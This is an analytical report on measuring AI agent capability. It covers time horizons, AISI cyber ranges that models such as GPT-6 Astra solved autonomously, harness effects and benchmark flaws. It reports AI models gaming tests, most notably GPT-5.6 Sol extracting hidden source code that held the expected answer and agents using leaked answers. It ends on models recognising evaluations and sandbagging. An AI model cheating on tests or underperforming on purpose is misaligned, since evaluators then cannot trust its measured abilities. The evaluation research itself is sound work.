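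Such differences can lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 25 hours on the other half, and Ord's model holds exactly within each half. Averaged over all the tasks, success falls to 80% at about 42 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.20 instead of the 0.32 expected with a single half-life. The low measured ratio is therefore evidence against a single failure rate for the whole suite, but not against a constant rate within one kind of task.

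Other causes probably contribute. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and because METR's formula treats such failures as extremely unlikely, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. To test this effect, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the improved results, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. This raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.26.

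Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they mix truly short tasks with longer ones. METR's correction for these errors raises Opus 4.6's ratio to about 0.17.

The shape of the curve matters most when an operation requires high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's model implies that an agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6, implies about 20 seconds. Neither number is a measurement, and METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

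### Time horizons for cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies a similar method to cybersecurity. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes.

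In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI could not yet tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

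AISI has much the same problem with long tasks as METR. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. The results therefore don't show at what task length either model's success rate would begin to fall.

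The token limit keeps the results comparable over time. Without it, some models succeed too often for AISI to fit a useful curve and calculate a horizon. But the limit also makes the horizons understate what the models can do. On simulated networks, where AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, it found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. If the same is true of the shorter tasks, the fixed limit understates the newest models' abilities most and makes progress look slower than it is.

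AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months, which makes it less likely that either trend comes from an odd choice of tasks, although both groups use short, self-contained problems with automatic scoring.

### What human time leaves out

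Two tasks that each take a person an hour can make very different demands on an agent, for example in how many steps they need. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, and a person who knows the method could solve it in under nine minutes at two seconds a move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a METR time horizon of about an hour, yet its accuracy collapsed on puzzles of about that size.

METR excludes some tasks that are long only because they repeat. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex program, where each repair reveals another fault and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. Such a task requires replanning, but the time a human takes to finish it does not measure how often.

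A setback that would delay a person only briefly can make an agent fail the whole task. On ToolMaze, one temporary false reply from a tool usually made an agent fail if the prompt contained no warning. A person who noticed the false reply could call the tool again, which would add perhaps a minute to the measured time.

Human working time includes whatever that particular person had to learn first, so unfamiliar tools can distort the comparison with a model in either direction. If a person spends half of a two-hour task reading the manual for a popular library, a model that learned the library in training can skip that half. But the same model may need many trial calls to use a private tool that the person's employer has used for years.

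Task length also depends on how well people know the project. METR's professionals get the same instructions as the agent and have not worked with the code before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project could be much faster. An intruder on an unknown network is more like the freelancer, so METR's times fit that case better than ordinary office work.

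### Less tidy tasks

Nearly all the tasks used for METR's series state clearly what the agent should produce. Real requests are often less clear, and they may involve other people or goals that no program can check. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

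METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond METR's own suite to nine existing benchmarks with public scores. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, some of only seconds or minutes. Many of these horizons are extrapolations because they fall outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks.

The November update added work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

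OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help in the company's everyday work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

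METR's formula gives a rough horizon for this work if each task is assumed to take the time at the middle of its range. The two October figures then imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview several months earlier. The implied slope is about 0.66, close to that of Opus 4.6 on METR's suite.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He argues that forecasts based on METR's chart exaggerate these horizons by factors of 33 and 41. He calculates those factors by comparing real work with an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability, not with a horizon METR measured. Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon on the chart itself, at 4 hours, which is 15 times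 the OpenAI figure.

Even that gap could come largely from differences in whose working time each scale uses. Naam notes that an expert in the field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task that OpenAI counts as 16 minutes could count as more than two hours on METR's scale.

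## Simulated attacks on computer networks

AISI's cyber time horizons are based on self-contained tasks. An intruder on a company's network, however, faces many connected machines, and what happens on one affects what is possible on the next. Evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether an agent can carry out this kind of attack from beginning to end.

### What a range adds to separate puzzles

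In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model finds a weakness in a system and uses it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles in April 2026. A year earlier, no model had solved any puzzle at that level. But each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real attack can take dozens of steps on many machines.

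On a range, the steps depend on each other, so a model that fails the twelfth of 32 steps gets no further, though it could still solve the other 31 if they were separate puzzles. The agent also has to remember what it has learned, because something it finds on one machine may only become useful hours later on another. Some machines are dead ends, and the agent has to recognise them before it uses up its tokens on them. Mistakes can also have delayed consequences, for example when the agent damages a service early on and only discovers much later that it needed that service.

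A range therefore tests planning, replanning and tool use together, which makes a failure hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that when an agent stalls, the record of its progress doesn't show why. The agent may lack the skill for that step, or it may be unable to keep a long operation on course.

Giving a model both kinds of test can help separate the two explanations. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 separate tasks, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. This suggests that GLM-5.2 is weaker at sustaining an operation than at the individual skills. However, AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

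### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI described its first two ranges in March 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The security company SpecterOps designed and built them, according to a statement by AISI on the company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. The designers built an attack route into each range.

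The researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps of The Last Ones on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single attempt by any model reached 22 steps.

Progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps. If s is the average number of steps and T is the number of tokens, then

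s = a + b × log₁₀(T),

where b is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so b is about 6.2 and a doubling adds about 1.9 steps. The first 10 million tokens bought nearly ten steps, and the next 90 million bought only six more.

A user needs money but no technical skill to obtain this improvement. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gains did not level off within the budgets the paper tested.

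If the gains continued on the same trend, Opus 4.6 would need about 380 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, at about $32,000 per attempt. The trend may not continue, because the measurements cover only one tenfold increase and a hard enough step could stop the model at any budget. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

A better model can improve results as much as a large increase in tokens. With 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had gained about as many steps from a tenfold increase in its token limit.

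Some of the figures for the larger budget come from very few attempts. In the chart that AISI published with the Mythos Preview results, three of the older models had 15 attempts at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million.

Cooling Tower was much harder, despite having fewer steps. The most recent models in the March paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none got beyond the third. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI warns against concluding that it is bad at attacking such equipment.

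### Average progress and full completion

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, but the same average could result from every attempt stopping at step 22. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven averaged about 18.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much work is left. The March paper estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole range and about six hours for the first 22 steps. The last ten steps would then take eight hours, or about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes each for the earlier ones. An agent that has completed 22 steps has done 69% of the steps but about 43% of the work. AISI's later publications put the total at 20 hours, which shows how uncertain such estimates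 are.

The compounding formula gives another reason to think the later steps are harder. If a model were equally reliable at every step, it would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to complete 30% of its attempts, since 0.963^32 is about 0.3. Its unfinished attempts would then end after about 12 steps on average, whereas Mythos Preview's lasted about 18. Seven attempts are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with agents completing the early steps fairly reliably and then failing at a few difficult ones.

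Evaluators need both measures. The average uses information from every attempt, so it can show progress even when no model finishes. Full completion is closer to what an attacker wants, although a real intruder who stops halfway could still steal data from the machines already compromised.

### How much ten attempts can show

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports these figures, along with three completions of The Last Ones by GPT-5.5.

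In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best completed the range six and seven times out of ten.

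With so few attempts, chance has a large influence on the totals. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The usual method adds and subtracts about two standard errors, but it works badly for small samples. For ten successes in ten attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, as if a failure were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. If p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, its two ends are

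[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

These are the intervals for The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Average steps | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

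The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both had the same underlying success rate and completed nine attempts between them, the newer version would account for six or more about 18% of the time. The completions on The Last Ones are therefore only weak evidence that the newer version is better. The Cooling Tower result also suggests that it is better, since the first version never completed that range.

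Kimi K3's single completion isn't enough to distinguish it from Opus 4.6 either, and their average progress is almost the same. The completion does show that an openly available model can sometimes carry out the whole operation without help. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The uncertainty grows when someone can retry. If the first version of Mythos Preview has a 30% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (pass@5) is about 83%. Using the ends of the interval for the per-attempt chance gives about 43% and 99%.

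The Last Ones can be completed without the most advanced skills. Kimi K3 completed the range once, but on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program runs. The leading models achieved that outcome on 20 tasks on average.

### Zero Energy

By the summer, The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the strongest models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing it. AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security.

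AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest of these simulated networks. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the fullest press account of AISI's technical report, describes separate areas for corporate systems, management and research. The protections include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors the machines for attacks.

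The designers did not build a route to the goal into the network. They gave the agent a starting computer but no login credentials. Its only objective was to recover the credential of a particular administrator account in the research area, and it received no hints about how to do so.

The Last Ones has a known series of steps, so AISI can measure how far each attempt gets. Zero Energy has no planned route, so the agent passes if it submits the correct credential, however it got there. Validators for classical planning problems work similarly, accepting any plan that reaches the goal. But a failed attempt on Zero Energy yields much less information, because there is no fixed list of steps to measure its progress against.

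| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| 95% Wilson interval | – | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost in tokens | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI also started a twelfth attempt with GPT-6 Astra, but an infrastructure problem cut it short. If that attempt were counted as a failure, the interval would be 65% to 99%, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would change little.

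These intervals apply only to this network, because all 12 attempts faced the same machines with the same weaknesses. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has at least a 76% chance of breaking into any hardened network. To estimate a success rate across networks, AISI would need many different ones, and each takes months to build.

Press reports give very different running times. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the fastest attempt in its headline. That attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The Jakarta Post mentions only this time, while Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* also gives the median of 15.4 hours. The figures are consistent, but the median is nearly three times as long as the fastest attempt and is the better guide to how long an attempt usually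 takes.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones, so the success on a harder network didn't depend on an unusually large token budget. The model's median time and cost were also less than half those of its predecessor.

### How the models solved it

According to AISI's technical report, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired one they had. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges and believes the models may be better than previous ones at solving problems on their own.

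This description covers all three abilities that other tests try to measure separately. An agent that changes its approach because of an experiment's result is replanning, and an agent has to understand why a tool failed to repair it. The behaviour AISI describes is more sophisticated than that of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on *ScrambleToolBench*, where both models mostly searched by trial and error instead of using the pattern in the changes.

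It is harder to tell how much the behaviour contributed to the result. A model can run an elaborate experiment and still succeed for a simpler reason, such as an unexpectedly easy way into the network. AISI could test this by rerunning the model without permission to write its own tools, or with the routes it used closed off.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is informative because Sol did so well on The Last Ones. It could almost manage a long operation along a planted route, but it never solved a hardened network where it had to find the route itself. These failures could come from weaker technical skill, weaker planning or both, and a pass or fail result can't distinguish between them.

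OpenAI classifies both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI considers its own results to support that classification. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests the second condition fairly directly. It is much weaker evidence for the first, since a single simulated network can't represent many real systems.

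### The misconfiguration and other limits

A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting computer, instead of having to break into outward-facing machines first. In a statement that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no credentials. The test shows what the models can do after someone has gained a foothold inside such a network, but not that they could have gained it themselves.

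The mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. But it makes the range easier than AISI intended, and the designers had not noticed it. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test starting positions outside and inside it. Comparing the results would show how much starting inside helps.

Other conditions also affect what the result means:

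| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The results don't describe the versions available to the public |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team or AI responded to incidents | The models didn't have to avoid or outpace anyone |
| A set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, was off because it worked badly in the simulation | The network lacked a defence that a real company could use |
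| The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later | Flaws that newer updates fix may have remained open |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Most real networks look different |
| The goal was a single credential | The models didn't have to find and remove data or stay hidden afterwards |
| The models had no internet access | They couldn't look up information or download tools |
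| No person guided the models, and AISI did not try larger budgets or a better harness | The models might do better with more support |

The first six rows concern how well the result carries over to real attacks, and most of them describe ways the test is easier than an attack on a well-run company. The unusual layout could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. A company with many forgotten old systems is probably easier to break into than Zero Energy, while one that relies on cloud services would require different skills.

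The last two rows suggest that the test underestimates the models. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the perfect scores partly support this, since they show that the range, like the task suites behind METR's and AISI's time horizons, was not hard enough to find the models' limits. But the results don't set a minimum for the models' success against real companies, where defences missing from the simulation would make attacks harder.

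Engadget reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did so before the year ended. The institute's forecasts were too low even though it kept raising them during the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A range that takes five months to build and fails to challenge a model the first time it is used is an inefficient way to measure progress. AISI also plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which will at least allow comparisons among those that don't yet solve it every time.

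The NCSC published its own interpretation on the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

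Haigh also considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. The two statements are compatible because Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, and a model could compromise a weaker network without being able to defeat the best defences. Haigh expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, because AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months.

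That forecast assumes the gap stays the same. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but warned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 provides some evidence that they might. It appeared about three months after Mythos Preview and completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with Mythos Preview's three.

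### Branching scenarios and a commercial evaluator

The Last Ones scores progress along one route, and Zero Energy scores only the result. Irregular, a company that sells AI security evaluations, scores agents on branching scenarios in CyScenarioBench. An agent may have several promising options at once, and its choice affects which options it has later. This makes the test closer to the network of linked facts in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, where an attractive first move could lead to a dead end.

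Branching makes partial progress harder to score. On a single chain, reaching step 20 is always more progress than reaching step 10. But if a scenario has two routes, one with eight difficult steps and the other with 20 easy ones, six steps along the first may be worth more than ten along the second. Evaluators have to decide how to compare progress on different routes, and the ranking of the models can depend on that decision.

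In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports results from the company's FrontierCyber evaluation, the model solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. The results on Irregular's shorter, separate challenges were much closer:

| Separate challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
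| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

In the first row, the two models differ by only six points, but on Zero Energy one failed every time and the other succeeded in every completed attempt. Two models that both do fairly well on separate challenges can still differ greatly in what they achieve over a long operation. Small differences compounding over many steps could explain part of this gap, but Zero Energy also requires the agent to find its own route.

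Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This seems to contradict AISI's result, probably because the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had strong protections, but it also had a router mistake and outdated software, and it lacked a set of Windows defences. Irregular has a commercial interest in evaluations that developers will pay for, so agreement with a government institute's tests would make its findings more convincing. But the two sets of results can't confirm or refute each other without a shared definition of a hardened target.

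The biggest gap in the Zero Energy test is that it had no security team that could have detected GPT-6 Astra. The bottom row of the table is relevant to this gap because GPT-6 Astra was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests, although it was far better at breaking into the network.

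## What changes a score without a change in ability

AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before testing it on Zero Energy. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused the task and scored zero, even though it would have been just as skilled at breaking into networks. A score can also change without any change in ability because of the harness, cheating, faulty tasks, leaked answers or the model recognizing that it is being tested.

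### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to play to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains that the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are therefore a stricter test of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks than *ScrambleToolBench*, whose tools did familiar jobs under arbitrary names.

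The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If people who finish a level typically take h actions and the model takes a, the model earns about (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. A model could total 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people needed, or by being more efficient but leaving some levels unfinished.

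When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, using two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
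| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These keep the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and shorten the history when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

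OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

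In Sinha and colleagues' addition test, losing earlier reasoning did not hurt performance, because the running total contained everything the model needed for the next step. In a game with hidden rules, the earlier reasoning also contains the model's theory of how the game works.

Astra's results fit this explanation. Reasoning effort hardly affected its scores with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness, scores mostly rose with effort. The exception is that Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because with reasoning off it wrote more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

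The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions, while the 99.9% is closer to what a user could get from Astra with the features OpenAI provides. Neither harness is neutral. A shared interface can disadvantage a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, and developers benefit from settings that raise their own scores.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

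A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. Researchers working with the foundation built harnesses around three of the public games and tested them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% partly measures the strategy people built into the harness. Safety evaluators still shouldn't dismiss such results, because someone planning a specific harmful operation could also build a specialised harness.

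Choosing a harness is part of elicitation, evaluators' attempt to get a model's best performance. So are adding warnings to the prompt and increasing the token budget, both of which raised scores in earlier examples. Evaluators can never be sure they have found the best set-up, but they can run a model in several harnesses, including its developer's own, and publish every result. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses.

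### How to count cheating

An agent can pass a task by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

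The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR drops them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and passes three by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57% if they drop those attempts, and 70% if they count it as success. Without cheating, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of those three tasks, so its true rate is between 40% and 70%. Dropping the attempts assumes that it would have done as well on those three as on the other seven, which overestimates its success rate if it cheats mainly on hard tasks.

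METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. Dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the middle estimate's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range the suite can measure reliably. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour estimate may partly reflect the prompt.

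Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

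Evaluators can resolve some of this uncertainty by closing the loophole and rerunning the task. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Improved monitoring flagged 11 problems that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaked answers, the agents still solved eight of the 11 problems, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 flagged problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still answered five correctly.

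The models solved 13 of the 22 flagged problems without the leaks, so their score would have been too low if every flagged answer had counted as a failure and too high if every one had counted as a success. The correction was tiny because BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. The same number of disputed attempts would change the score far more on METR's long tasks, because there are few of them.

Whether an exploit should count also depends on what the test is for. Code that exploits a flaw in the scorer is worthless to someone who needs working software, but an unplanned way into a protected system may be what an attacker wants. On Zero Energy, AISI accepted any route to the credential.

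### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

A score can also be wrong when the model follows the rules. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

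Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and therefore rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could pass none of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the slow progress near the top may have been due more to the test than to the models.

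GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. Such strict tests therefore give a model that has seen the answer a higher score than an equally able model that hasn't.

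To look for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The experiment shows that answers had leaked into training data, but not how much the leaks raised each model's total score.

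OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a program flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

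Weak tests raise scores by passing incomplete solutions. The engineers most often chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The other common faults can fail a model that did reasonable work: tests that are too strict, and descriptions that omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour.

The engineers considered about 25% of the benchmark's tasks unfair to the model, not counting those with weak tests. A model that failed all the unfair tasks could score at most about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed some of them by guessing the unstated requirements or knowing the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

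The February audit was more likely to find faults that lower scores, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. It would have missed a problem that models always pass because its tests are weak. To find faults that raise scores, auditors need to examine successes too. New, privately written tasks are the best protection against leaked answers.

### When a model recognises a test

A model might behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, just as a student may not try as hard on a test they know doesn't count towards the final grade. It could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to get a better score.

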